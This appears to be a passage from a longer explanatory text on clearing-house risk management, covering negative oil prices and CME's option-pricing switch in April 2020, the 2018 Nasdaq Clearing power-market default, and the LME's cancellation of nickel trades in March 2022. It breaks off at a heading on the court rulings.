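The settlement price matters more than any single trade, because the clearing house uses it to calculate what each member owes or receives for the day. For the May contract, the settlement price came from two minutes of trading in the price difference between the May and June contracts. The June contract stayed well above zero and settled at $20.43 on Monday.

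### The cost of assuming a floor

Suppose a trader bought one May contract at the opening price of $17.73. If zero is the floor, the most the trader can lose is

$17.73 × 1,000 = $17,730.

At the actual settlement price, the loss was

($17.73 + $37.63) × 1,000 = $55,360.

Of that loss, $37,630 came from the price falling below zero, the supposed floor. For a similar contract in London, the broker Interactive Brokers required initial margin of $8,462.50, which would have covered less than a sixth of the loss. Even if a clearing house had collected the full purchase price as margin, it would have held less than a third of what the trader owed.

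Futures margin works even when prices are negative, because each day the losing side pays the change in the settlement price multiplied by 1,000 barrels. A risk manager could have entered a fall of $56 as a stress scenario and collected enough money to cover it, but this would have been hard to propose with oil at $18, since it implied a price well below zero.

CME's futures systems handled the negative prices. Five days before the collapse, CME Clearing told members in *Testing opportunities in CME's "New Release" environment for negative prices and strikes* (2020) that its trading and clearing systems would "continue to function normally" at negative prices, and that its file formats already supported them. CME had long cleared contracts on the difference between two oil prices, which is often negative.

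The CFTC's *Cleared Derivatives Markets* (2021) found that losses on individual products exceeded the margin clearing houses held unusually often in March and April 2020. Shortfalls on members' whole portfolios were much rarer and stayed within the clearing houses' tolerances, because gains or spare margin on one product often offset losses on another. Some of the largest product shortfalls were in contracts close to expiry, which few traders still held. These findings cover two months and several clearing houses, so they reveal little about how close any one member came to trouble on 20 April.

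### Why the option formula failed

A call option on a futures contract gives its owner the right to buy the contract at a fixed price, called the strike. To value options in its margin scenarios, CME used the economist Fischer Black's 1976 formula for some products and the Whaley method for its main oil option. The Whaley method allows for early exercise but makes the same assumption as Black's formula about how prices move.

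Let F be the futures price, K the strike, T the time to expiry in years, r the interest rate and σ the volatility of percentage price changes. Let N(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Black's value for a call is

C = e^(−rT) × [F N(d₁) − K N(d₂)]

where

d₁ = [ln(F/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

With F at −37.63 and a strike of 10, calculating d₁ requires the logarithm of −3.763. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the formula returns no value.

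The restriction applies even while the price is positive. Black's formula assumes that the futures price at expiry is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. It therefore assigns zero probability to a negative price, as does a simulation based on logarithmic price changes.

Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician, had proposed an alternative in 1900, in which price changes are normally distributed in dollars. Let s be the standard deviation of the price change between now and expiry, and let n(x) be the height of the standard normal curve at x. Bachelier's value for a call is

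C = e^(−rT) × [(F − K) N(d) + s n(d)], where d = (F − K)/s.

Bachelier's formula subtracts the strike from the price instead of dividing by it, so neither needs to be positive. If the futures price is −$37.63, the strike is zero and the standard deviation of the price at expiry is $20, a call option is worth about 23 cents a barrel before interest. The price settled at $18.27 on Friday 17 April. Starting from that price, with a standard deviation of $10, the model gives a 3.4% chance of a price below zero at expiry.

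On Tuesday 21 April, CME announced two changes to its margins for oil options, both effective after the close on Wednesday. CME Clearing's *Performance Bond Requirements* (2020) raised the volatility change in the 16 SPAN scenarios from 40% to 50% for the nearest month. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) replaced the lognormal pricing formula with Bachelier's. Raising the volatility range is the usual remedy when a listed scenario has proved too mild, but it could not have solved this problem on its own, because a lognormal price stays above zero at any volatility.

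Percentage changes also stop making sense around zero. CFTC staff calculated Monday's return on the nearest contract as −306%. On Tuesday the price rose by $47.64, but dividing that increase by the starting price of −$37.63 gives a "return" of −127%. The staff dropped the figure from their table of gains, calling it "nonsensical".

### A trigger between $8 and $11

Weeks earlier, around 1 April, CME had told the CFTC that it was taking steps to support negative prices. On 3 April, CME Group's *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020) marked oil contracts as eligible for negative prices but said that CME did not yet support such trading.

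On 8 April, CME Clearing (2020) announced its plan for options. If any WTI futures contract settled between $8 and $11, CME might switch its oil options to Bachelier's formula. If any settled below $8, it would switch from the next trade date. It would give one day's notice before any change. Clearing houses use this kind of revision trigger for their margin models, and this one was fairly good on paper because the thresholds were public, the replacement was ready, and CME already used that formula for options on price differences.

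| Date of settlement | May contract | Action under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | $22.76 | None |
| 17 April | $18.27 | None |
| 20 April | −$37.63 | CME must switch |
| 21 April | $10.01 | CME may switch |

The price settled $7.27 above the top of the band on 17 April and $45.63 below the bottom at the next settlement. The first settlement price to set off the trigger was therefore one the old formula could not handle. The market traded between $8 and $11 during Monday's session, but the plan counted only settlement prices.

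The promised timing was also hard to keep. The next trade date began at 6 p.m. on Monday, three and a half hours after settlement, which left no room for a day's notice. CME gave notice on Tuesday and first used the new formula in the margin run at the end of Wednesday's trading, after the May contract had expired.

Whether the plan works depends on m, the largest fall in price between one settlement and the next. The price can settle at $8 without forcing a switch, so the next settlement can be as low as 8 − m. If the new formula is ready for the following day's margin run, the plan works as long as m is less than $8. With the delay that actually occurred, one more margin run uses the old formula, so two such falls in a row must total less than $8, and m must be less than $4. On 9 March, a month before CME published the plan, the price fell 25% in a day from about $41, a drop of roughly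 $10.

The plan looks much safer when price moves are measured in percentages. A price that starts at $18.27 and loses a quarter of its value every day settles at $13.70, $10.28, $7.71 and $5.78, so it passes through the band gradually and never reaches zero. The thresholds therefore leave plenty of time if price moves are proportional to the price. That assumption made the old formula unusable, so a trigger can rely on the same faulty assumption as the model it is supposed to replace.

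A trigger like this leaves time to act only if the price takes longer to move from the threshold to the dangerous level than the model's owner takes to respond. Checking prices every minute would have given the warning only a few hours earlier on Monday, and the switch took two days.

CME could have avoided the race by switching formulas on 8 April, while the price was still above $20. But the two formulas give different values, so some traders would have owed more margin and others less, and every broker would have had to adjust its systems for an event that might never happen. Waiting for the trigger spared brokers that work if prices recovered, but otherwise left them to do it during an extremely chaotic week in the oil market.

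### Complaints about the switch

Four of CME's largest clearing members criticised its timing, according to *CME was ill-prepared for negative oil prices, FCMs say*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. (FCMs, or futures commission merchants, are brokers that handle clients' futures trades.) Some of the four suggested that CME sent the margin instructions for the new model late, and that the delay exposed them to undue risk.

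In CNBC's *CME boss says his exchange is not for retail investors*, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, said that "the futures market worked to perfection." He said it was "no secret" that prices could go negative, because CME had worked with regulators for two weeks before announcing that it would allow this. In a later presentation on its margin practices, CME Group (2020) said it had managed the pandemic without new rules or procedures and had given at least 24 hours' notice of margin increases.

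Duffy was talking about futures and the members were complaining about options, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Futures did keep trading below zero, as CME had promised. But even with the right formula in its own systems, a clearing house depends on its members to collect money from clients, and they cannot do that accurately until they have the new margin figures.

### A broker that knew

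Interactive Brokers, a large American broker, had read CME's notices and was rewriting its software to accept negative prices. It had started testing the changes but had not yet deployed them for crude oil. The regulator, the CFTC, described the consequences in a 2021 settlement, *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC*, in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The firm's customers held two kinds of oil contract that settle in cash based on the price of the main WTI contract. When that price fell below zero, the software that distributed market data rejected the new prices as errors. Customers could not see the prices properly, place orders at negative prices, or enter new orders to sell what they held. The firm's credit system did not receive the prices either, so it overvalued the accounts and classified customers who had run out of margin as solvent. It therefore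 did not start selling their positions, as it normally would have.

A separate flaw let customers buy too much as the price fell. The system capped the initial margin on the London WTI contract at the contract's full value. This cap relied on the implicit assumption that oil could not fall below zero, in which case a buyer could lose no more than the purchase price. At $2.50 a barrel, the cap reduced the margin on 1,000 barrels from $8,462.50 to $2,500, which let customers open more than three times as many contracts as the firm's ordinary margin would have allowed. At 10 cents, it would have reduced the margin to $100.

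To prevent trouble at expiry, the firm already barred customers from holding the main WTI contract close to settlement, a common restriction on contracts that end in physical delivery. It had not restricted cash-settled contracts, because they carry no risk of delivery. After April it stopped customers from opening new positions in cash-settled futures during their last five trading days.

Interactive Brokers compensated 272 customers. The CFTC ordered restitution of $82.57 million, which it credited as already paid, and a penalty of $1.75 million. The firm had offered each eligible customer the difference between a settlement at zero and one at −$37.63 a barrel. The restitution therefore measures losses at prices below zero, which the software left out, and corresponds to about 2,200 contracts of 1,000 barrels each.

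By 22 April, Interactive Brokers had fixed enough of its systems for customers to see negative prices and trade at them, which suggests that the remaining work was small. On 20 April, a risk register or planning document at the firm could truthfully have listed negative oil prices, but the software that valued accounts and set margin still excluded them, so customers were no better off than if nobody had listed them.

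### The dispute over causes

CFTC staff wrote that the collapse "coincided" with a glut of oil, a shortage of storage, high open interest and thin trading, but said they were not identifying its root cause. Berkovitz (2020), a CFTC commissioner, called the report "incomplete and inadequate" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*. The campaign group Better Markets also criticised it. Scott Mixon, a senior CFTC official, told Weber (2020) that staff had wanted to avoid mixing "debatable conclusions with bulletproof facts".

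Berkovitz doubted that storage explained much. Cushing held about 60 million barrels in mid-April and had room for another 16 million. It had generally held more than 60 million from December 2015 to June 2017 without disrupting the contract. However, press reports said customers had already booked the remaining space, which would have made it unavailable to other traders even while it was empty. The staff had no other evidence of this, so it remains unclear how much storage mattered.

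He also pointed out that supply and demand were much the same on Tuesday, when the contract settled at $10.01. This is a strong objection to any explanation based on storage alone. It is weaker against one based on forced selling, because holders closed about 95,000 of the 108,593 contracts during Monday's session, leaving far fewer people who still had to sell on Tuesday.

Berkovitz's other main complaint was that the staff had counted "trade at settlement" orders without analysing their effect on the price. A trader using one agrees to buy at the day's settlement price, plus or minus up to 10 cents, before anyone knows what that price will be. Someone who buys this way and sells ordinary contracts during the day profits if the settlement price is below their average selling price, and their selling may help push it there. On 20 April, traders exchanged 11,568 contracts at the 10-cent limit,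 compared with 164 in the whole of 2019. The CFTC had brought two earlier cases over the use of these orders to manipulate prices. A class-action notice reposted on the traders' forum NexusFi contains a similar allegation about 20 April, which the defendants deny.

Others blamed CME's own warnings. Hart Energy reported that Harold Hamm, founder of the oil producer Continental Resources, complained to the CFTC that a CME reminder just before noon on Monday had sent the price down to about $4. CME had also written on 8 April, with "NOT" in capitals, that it would not list negative strike prices until it had changed its option model. This applied only to option strikes, but a hurried reader could have taken it as a promise that nothing would trade below zero before the change.

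The option formula would have failed under either explanation. The cause matters more for judging how likely a repeat is. A glut can return with the next collapse in demand, while the risk of manipulation depends on the trading rules and how well regulators enforce them. The cause also affects whether a risk manager would think to list the scenario, because someone listing shocks to supply and demand would probably not include a trading pattern in the last half hour before settlement.

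### Back to the old formula

On 13 May 2020, the CFTC reminded exchanges, brokers and clearing houses that it expected them to prepare for further negative prices. By early June, according to Risk.net's *A positive response to negative oil prices*, some analysts had already removed the April data from their models as outliers.

They deleted the day because applying its return of −306% to oil at $70 produces a price of about −$144, which hardly anyone would call plausible. But deleting it also removes the evidence that the price can go negative. Converting the data to dollar changes would keep that evidence, and the same day would then be a fall of $55.90, which takes oil from $70 to $14.10.

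On 31 August 2020, CME returned every affected product to its previous formula, as set out in CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020). There was a reasonable case for this, since percentage moves often describe oil's behaviour at ordinary prices better than dollar moves do. However, Risk.net's article noted some evidence in favour of Bachelier's formula for options up to three or four months from expiry, even at positive prices. With the old formulas back in place, CME would again have to switch in time if prices approached zero.

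The choice between dollars and percentages still comes up. CME Group (2026) announced in May that it would change the volatility floor in part of its crude oil margin model from normal to lognormal, to keep coverage more consistent relative to the value of the contracts. A volatility floor keeps a model's estimate of price moves from falling too low after a quiet period. A normal floor is fixed in dollars, while a lognormal floor is a percentage of the price. With oil at $70, a daily floor of $1.40 is the same as one of 2%. At $110 the 2% floor rises to $2.20, which gives better protection. At $5 it shrinks to 10 cents, and the model's other components have to allow for anything larger.

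## The Nasdaq power-market default, September 2018

In September 2018, one trader's default cost the other members of Nasdaq Clearing €107 million. Nasdaq Clearing is a Stockholm clearing house, owned by the American exchange group, that clears Nordic and German electricity futures. The trader, Einar Aas, had made enough money from electricity to be Norway's largest taxpayer in 2016. Two prices that usually moved together moved apart, and the clearing house then had to find someone to take over a very large position. The software could handle every price, unlike when oil traded below zero nineteen months later.

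### The bet

German electricity cost more than Nordic electricity, and Aas bet that the gap would narrow. A trader can make this bet by buying Nordic futures and selling German ones. If both prices rise or fall by the same amount, the gain on one contract cancels the loss on the other, so the trader gains or loses money only when the gap changes.

Aas cleared his own trades. Many clearing houses make individuals go through a broker, who guarantees their trades and so has a reason to watch their positions. In FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), a futures industry conference report, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said Aas had been increasing his position for months and had posted more margin each time, as the rules required.

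### A discount for opposite positions

Suppose a clearing house assumes that the Nordic price and the German price can each move by €4 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before it can close a position. A trader buys one MWh of Nordic power and sells one MWh of German power. Separately, the two contracts would require €8 of margin. But the trader loses €8 only if the Nordic price falls by €4 while the German price rises by €4, which will seldom happen if the two usually move together. So the clearing house gives a discount, say 50%, and collects €4.

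| Nordic price | German price | Trader's result | Does €4 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | 0 | Yes |
| −4 | −4 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | +4 | −4 | Yes |
| −3 | +3 | −6 | No |
| −4 | +4 | −8 | No |

In the fourth row, both prices stay within their assumed ranges, so a back-test of either contract on its own would record no exception that day. The trader still owes €2 more than the clearing house holds, because the discount excludes from the margin calculation the scenarios in which both contracts lose heavily.

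A discount of this kind implies a correlation. If the two prices are equally volatile, with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the gap between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A clearing house that sets every margin at the same number of standard deviations should then give a discount of

1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 78% with a correlation of 0.9, 50% with a correlation of 0.5, and 29% with no correlation. It is zero if the prices always move in opposite directions.

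*Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) describes how Nasdaq calculated margin. Nasdaq set the basic margin to cover 99.2% of recent two-day price moves, added a 25% buffer, and then halved the result because it expected German and Nordic prices to keep moving in parallel. It charged Aas nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held a large share of a shrinking market.

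### Monday 10 September

Aas lost money on both the Nordic and German sides of his trade. Heavy rain lowered power prices in the Nordic countries, which rely on hydroelectric dams, while a jump in the price of carbon permits raised them in Germany, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard.

The gap on the contract for 2019 widened by €5.56 that day. *Further information regarding Member Default* (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018) reports that the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and that 99% of daily changes had been below €1. Nasdaq Clearing's margin model covered a change of about €4. The gap had widened on every trading day of the previous week, by a total of €2.65, and Aas had met each margin call.

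Nasdaq (2018) called the move a true "Black Swan" event, 17 times larger than a normal day's change. That multiple makes the model's failure look worse than it was, because Monday's move was 39% larger than what the model covered. It was three and a half times as large as the previous record, which was itself about five times a normal day's change.

The margin model had performed well in back-tests before the default. *Default at Nasdaq Clearing*, an analysis of the clearing house's public disclosures by the financial data firm Clarus, found only eight margin breaches in 46,065 back-test observations for energy. A model designed to cover 99.2% of cases would normally produce nearly 370. The largest of the eight breaches was €286,000. Clarus inferred that the tests included no portfolio like Aas's, or that the historical data included no comparable market move.

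On Monday Nasdaq demanded more margin during the day, and Aas could not pay all of it. The clearing house declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

### Four bidders

Nasdaq Clearing had 166 members in its commodities market and standing agreements with six of them to help close out a defaulter's positions. It invited four members to a closed auction because it wanted firms that could take on a significant part of the position and feared that selling more openly would cause extreme price moves. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond what Aas had posted, and this loss passed down the default waterfall.

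| Layer | Amount used |
|---|---|
| Aas's margin and default fund contribution | All of it |
| Nasdaq's first layer of capital | €7 million, all of it |
| Other members' contributions to the commodities fund | €107 million of €166 million |
| Nasdaq's second layer of capital | None |
| Default fund shared with Nasdaq's other markets | None |

Nasdaq's own money therefore covered about 6% of the loss. Each surviving member had to replace roughly 68% of its contribution within days, and all did so by the following Monday.

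Members later recovered much of this. Nasdaq's *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018) announced that Aas had agreed to liquidate his estate for their benefit. Nasdaq also paid them about €20 million. *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), by Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, cites Nasdaq's estimate of their final losses as SEK 250–350 million, or very roughly €24–33 million.

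### How much of the loss came from the price

Nasdaq has not published the size of Aas's position or margin, but it said his portfolio accounted for less than 5% of all initial margin in its commodities service. Clarus puts that total at €1.5 billion in March 2018. If the total was similar in September, Aas had posted at most about €75 million.

That margin was meant to cover a €4 move, but the gap widened by 39% more than that. The uncovered part of Monday's move therefore cost at most about 39% of €75 million, or €29 million, so at least €85 million of the €114 million loss came from something else. For the price move alone to explain the whole loss, Aas would have needed about €290 million of margin, nearly a fifth of the total.

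The estimate is crude because he also held contracts for other periods, which may have moved differently, and prices kept moving until the auction ended. But the total margin would need to have almost quadrupled since March for the price move alone to account for the loss. *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*, a Risk.net article, reported a similar suspicion in the market that the four-member auction had turned a relatively small breach into a huge loss.

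The size of the position is the other possible cause. At €4 of margin per MWh, €75 million corresponds to about 19 million MWh. In early September, Nasdaq cleared about 5.4 million MWh of Nordic power a day and about 0.5 million of German power. A position near that limit would have equalled three and a half days of Nordic clearing at Nasdaq and about seven weeks of German clearing, but the margin model allowed only two days to close it. Buyers could hedge some of the German side elsewhere, but they would still want compensation for taking on such a large position.

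Margin that rises in proportion to a position does not account for the way selling costs grow with size. If each additional MWh sold lowers the price by k, selling Q of them costs about kQ²/2, so a position 20 times as large costs 400 times as much to sell. If closing 1 million MWh costs €250,000, closing 20 million costs €100 million, while margin at €4 per MWh rises only from €4 million to €80 million. The coherent risk measures of Artzner and colleagues also double the requirement when a position doubles, so they have the same limitation unless the modeller first includes selling costs in the loss for each scenario.

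BIS illustrates the point with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008. Lehman had $9 trillion of interest rate swaps at a London clearing house, and closing them used only about a third of its margin. The swaps were fairly balanced and traded in an even larger market, whereas Aas's much smaller portfolio was concentrated in a market with few buyers.

It is harder to tell how much of the loss came from the auction and how much from the position itself. More bidders might have offered a better price, but they would also have learned that the clearing house had to trade, and the losing bidders could have used that knowledge against the winner. If only four firms could absorb the position, inviting 40 would have added little competition. Travis Nesmith, a risk specialist at the US Federal Reserve, said at the FIA conference that when few members can take over a portfolio, the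 clearing house should allow for that in its risk management from the start. Hester Serafini, who ran ICE Clear U.S., said her firm would have charged extra margin for a position of that size, and that the charge would have covered the loss.

Position limits did not help. Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial supervisor, confirmed in *Nasdaq Clearing AB* (2018) that Aas had not exceeded them. The limits are designed to prevent disruption in the physical electricity market, not to protect the clearing house from a member who cannot pay.

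### The supervisor's findings

In January 2021 Finansinspektionen gave Nasdaq Clearing a warning and fined it SEK 300 million, more than half the firm's 2019 turnover. None of the breaches the regulator found concerned the €4 spread assumption or the number of bidders.

It objected first to the membership rules. Nasdaq set a minimum level of capital for each category of member, regardless of how much risk the member took, and checked members' capital once a year using their annual reports. Aas was the only private individual among the members, and the published rules allowed this only because they didn't require members in his category to be companies.

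Finansinspektionen also found that the auction had not ended the clearing house's exposure. Nasdaq had auctioned new contracts that mirrored Aas's rather than selling his, and it then held both sets until June 2019. Nasdaq argued that the two sets cancelled out perfectly. They matched much more closely than Aas's own offsetting positions had, but Finansinspektionen objected that they had different terms and paid out at different times, so the firm was still carrying risk while its press releases said that it had closed out the portfolio.

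The third breach was an error in margin discounts. After one type of electricity contract switched from euros to kronor in 2015, staff did not convert the amounts to euros before offsetting them against contracts in euros. On the day Nasdaq reported the error in November 2018, its margins were about €50 million too low. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established a causal link between this error and the losses from Aas's default.

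Nasdaq replied that the law was unclear and that the supervisor had approved its membership rules in annual reviews. Buli reported a statement to Reuters in which Nasdaq accepted that the default had shown room for improvement but said it also showed that "our system worked". That is partly right, since the commodities fund absorbed the loss and the market stayed open. But the system was supposed to survive the default of the two members whose failure would cause the largest losses, and a single member that Finansinspektionen called relatively minor had used up nearly two thirds of the fund.

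The administrative court, Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021), rejected Nasdaq's appeal in December 2021. Nasdaq then took the case to the administrative court of appeal, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), which gave its judgment in November 2022.

### What Nasdaq changed

Within days of the default, Nasdaq raised margins on spread positions and increased the share of price moves that its margins had to cover. It committed a further SEK 200 million of its own money to cover losses before the members' contributions were used, at first for 90 days and then until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018). It stopped accepting private individuals as members in 2019. It also introduced exposure limits and a minimum credit standard, raised some capital requirements, and began collecting financial data from members every quarter, or every month for riskier ones.

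The cost of selling a large position took longer to address. In May 2019 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, was still urging Nasdaq in *Measures needed for a safer and more efficient infrastructure* (2019) to allow more fully for this cost and to collect the money in advance from the members who created the risk.

The FIA discussion covered how other clearing houses ran auctions. ICE let firms that were not clearing members bid, and if a member refused to bid, ICE could use that member's default fund contribution before the contributions of members that did bid. Eurex Clearing, a German clearing house, rehearsed its auctions regularly, and its strategy chief recalled that the first rehearsals had been "really hard".

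### A missing combination or a number too small

There is good evidence that the model listed this kind of price move but set it too mild. The model included a widening gap and set it at €4, two and a half times the record. A 50% discount also allows for losses on both contracts, but not heavy losses on both. Replacing €4 with €6 would have covered Monday's move, and Nasdaq raised spread margins as one of its first responses. FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports that many clearing members had margin breaches in the same period, which suggests that margins were too low more generally.

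According to Clarus, Nasdaq's stress tests for the default fund in the year to March 2018 had produced estimates that one member's default could cost up to €94 million beyond margin, and two members' defaults up to €116 million. The actual loss of €114 million was close to the second figure, but the disclosures do not identify the members or scenarios, so the match may be a coincidence.

The argument that the default came from an unlisted combination of events rests on the margin discount and the sale of Aas's position. Rain in Scandinavia and carbon prices in Germany can easily change on the same day, and a discount based on past correlation gives little weight to that possibility. The Bank of England's later simulations deliberately include broken correlations to try to find such days in advance. More importantly, BIS found no charge in Aas's margin for the possibility that prices would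 turn against a position too large to sell near the market price.

Nasdaq could also have covered that cost by assuming a large enough widening in the spread scenario. On the estimate above, collecting the extra €114 million would have required a widening of at least €10, more than six times the record, and Nasdaq would have charged every spread trader for a problem that only the largest had. The price move therefore fits the first reading, but most of the loss fits the second. Nasdaq could also have checked the missing item on any ordinary day, since it knew how many contracts Aas held and which members might be able to buy them.

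## Cancelled nickel trades in London, March 2022

Nasdaq knew how large Einar Aas's position was before he defaulted. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) and its clearing house, LME Clear, did not know the full size of the positions that would lose money if the nickel price rose, because traders held much of that risk in private contracts. When the price more than trebled in three trading days, the LME closed the market and cancelled that morning's trades, worth about $12 billion. Members met the remaining margin calls, so the default fund lost nothing. Two of the firms that had sold nickel at the high prices put their lost profits at $471 million.

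### Three trading days

The LME's main nickel contract is for delivery in three months. Someone who sells it without having the metal is "short" and has to buy nickel, or buy back the contract, before delivery, so they lose money if the price rises. Several companies had built large short positions well before March, ostensibly as hedges, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's review for the LME, quoted in investingLive's *LME publishes independent review of the 2022 nickel market fiasco* (2023).

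Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and metal prices rose. The High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) describes what followed. On Friday 4 March, nickel rose 6.8% to $28,919 a tonne, and LME Clear called for $2.6 billion of margin during the day, 40% more than its previous record. On Monday the price rose 69%, nearly five times the next largest daily move in 20 years, and LME Clear called for another $7.05 billion. Three clearing members paid late, and two said they were out of cash. Senior managers met that afternoon, attributed the rise to fear of sanctions on Russian supply, and left the market open.

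| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, close | $48,078 | |
| Tuesday, 4:49 a.m. | About $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the automatic price controls |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 p.m. | | The LME cancels all nickel trades made since midnight |

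At 7:24 a.m. LME Clear's head of market risk circulated a calculation showing that, at a price of $80,000, members would have to find another $19.75 billion by nine o'clock. At least five would probably default, and the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, thought four others were at risk. As far as he knew, the exchange had not had two members in default at once in modern times.

### Positions behind the members

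A short position can affect a clearing house that has no record of it. Suppose a nickel producer sells 10,000 tonnes to a bank for future delivery under a private ("over-the-counter") contract. The bank does not want to bet on nickel, so it sells 10,000 tonnes on the LME. LME Clear has a record of the bank's sale but not of the producer's. If nickel rises by $20,000 a tonne, the bank owes the clearing house $200 million in cash and has a claim for the same amount on the producer. The bank's ability to pay may depend on a company that LME Clear has never assessed. If the producer has used twelve banks, no single bank knows the total either.

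Oliver Wyman found that one company held its short position through twelve LME members. The ten largest short positions were spread over an average of five members each. Three of the ten were entirely private, five were partly private, and two were wholly on the exchange. The only holder it named was Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel. Press reports had concentrated on Tsingshan, but Home (2023) counted four big short holders central to the episode, along with one financial firm on the other side.

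Some of this could have been discovered. Newspapers had reported on Tsingshan's position before 8 March, and on Monday a few senior people at the LME were already speculating that short holders were driving up the price. But Chamberlain did not know about the large short positions when he decided on Tuesday morning that the market had become disorderly.

The hidden positions also undermined the more basic assumption in margin models that price moves are random events happening to members. In a short squeeze, margin calls help cause the next price move. According to Oliver Wyman, the record calls on Friday and Monday drained cash from the market, and short holders who could not keep paying had to buy nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price up and led to larger calls. Collecting more margin in January would have made the system safer, but demanding the same amount on the morning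 of 8 March would have forced more buying.

The size of the call depended almost entirely on which price LME Clear used. A second calculation that morning included the new trades but valued everything at Monday's close, and the call fell to $750 million according to the High Court, or $570 million according to the Court of Appeal in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). Each extra $1,000 on the price of nickel therefore added roughly $600 million to what members owed.

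### Cancelling one half of a hedge

At nine o'clock, at least 25 executives met online to discuss four options. They could let the morning's trades stand and call margin at the morning's prices, which everyone who spoke found unacceptable, or at Monday's closing price, which Adrian Farnham, the chief executive of LME Clear, refused to do. They could adjust the prices of the trades, but that would bind people to deals they had never agreed to. The fourth option was to cancel the trades. Nobody could identify the moment when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to Monday's close and cancelled all trades made after midnight.

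Companies that had been short since before Tuesday no longer faced margin calls at $80,000, and anyone who had bought at the peak was released from the purchase. The cancellation hurt those who had sold that morning. The hedge fund group Elliott had acquired options in 2021 to buy nickel at between $23,000 and $27,000, and it was selling as the price rose. Elliott kept the options, which were still valuable at Monday's closing price, but lost sales that it said would have earned $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million.

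Elliott lost a gain. A firm with no view on nickel at all could have ended up with a loss. Suppose that at 7 a.m. on 8 March a firm buys 1,000 tonnes from a dealer under a private contract at $78,000 and sells 1,000 tonnes on the LME at $80,000. If P is the later price of nickel, its result per tonne is

(P − 78,000) + (80,000 − P) = 2,000.

P drops out, so the firm has locked in $2 million. Then the LME cancels the sale. The private contract still stands because it is outside the exchange's rules, so the firm is left with P − 78,000 per tonne.

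| Value at Monday's close of $48,078 | Both trades stand | LME sale cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Private purchase at $78,000 | −$29.9 million | −$29.9 million |
| LME sale at $80,000 | +$31.9 million | |
| Total | +$2.0 million | −$29.9 million |

The firm could not sell again on the LME, because the nickel market stayed closed until 16 March. A firm that had bought on the LME and sold privately would have been left short during a squeeze.

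Every price scenario would have shown a gain of $2 million, so none would have revealed this loss. The London exchange had changed the rule for what each outcome paid, as one exchange did in the election example when it voided its Adams contracts.

Regulation 22 of the LME's published rulebook allowed the exchange to cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate. European law, which Britain had kept, required exchanges to have such a power for exceptional cases. Like the brokers who had read about negative oil prices, a trader could know the rule and still use a model that treated every completed trade as final. The LME cancelled Jane Street's trades even though they had passed through LME Clear and become full contracts. It also cancelled Elliott's, which were still waiting for the system to match them.

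The cancellation reduced LME Clear's risk of a loss. A stress test of the default fund, such as the one the Bank of England ran in 2025, cannot measure harm to people whose trades the exchange has cancelled.

### The exchange's defence

Elliott and Jane Street asked the High Court to declare the cancellation unlawful. The LME based its defence on what happens after a member defaults. LME Clear takes over the member's positions and has to close them. If those positions are short, it has to buy nickel, and everybody in the market knows it. Its buying raises the price, which raises the margin that other short holders owe, and more of them default. Farnham called this a "death spiral". A member in default also can't trade copper or aluminium, so the disruption would have spread beyond nickel.

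The LME also argued that the morning's prices were not worth protecting. Chamberlain could attribute Monday's rise to the war, but he found no overnight news that could explain the price doubling in five hours. The futures price had lost its connection with the value of physical nickel. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, lists that connection as one feature of an orderly market and large, unmanaged short positions as one cause of disorder.

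Farnham had a separate reason for refusing to let the trades stand with margin based on Monday's price. Nobody knew what nickel was worth on Tuesday. If it was worth anything like $80,000, LME Clear would be holding about $19 billion too little collateral while guaranteeing every contract. He told the court that this would have been "wholly irresponsible". He also could not wait, since other metals were still trading and members close to default could have kept adding to their positions.

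### The traders' case

The traders replied that a large price move is not the same as disorder. Short holders who have to buy will pay high prices, and buying to close a short position is routine. Orders were being matched and published, and nobody suggested that the trades were mistakes. On this view the price had a good explanation, which Chamberlain missed because he did not look for it. He had decided within about 20 minutes of waking, after some research on his phone, and did not know that his staff had switched off the price controls.

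They also said the process was one-sided. Members worried about margin calls had telephoned Chamberlain, and at least one urged him to cancel the trades. The sellers heard about the cancellation afterwards. Elliott argued that once the LME had suspended trading, it could have invited the sellers to an online meeting and still decided the same day.

They argued, most awkwardly for the exchange, that if the morning's prices were meaningless, LME Clear could have used Monday's price to calculate margin instead. Its rules let it amend any price that did not reflect the market, so, they said, it could have let the trades stand and made a margin call of well under $1 billion. LME Clear said Monday's price was too unreliable for that, but then used it to calculate margin on nickel throughout the closure.

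The High Court accepted Farnham's argument that a fair price for Monday evening was no guide to Tuesday morning. This only partly answers the objection, because the older short positions must have accounted for most of the $19.75 billion, and cancelling Tuesday's trades left them in place. If nickel had reopened at $80,000, the shortfall would have returned. The week's closure probably reduced the danger more than the cancellations did, because it gave Tsingshan time to arrange support from its banks.

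### What the courts decided

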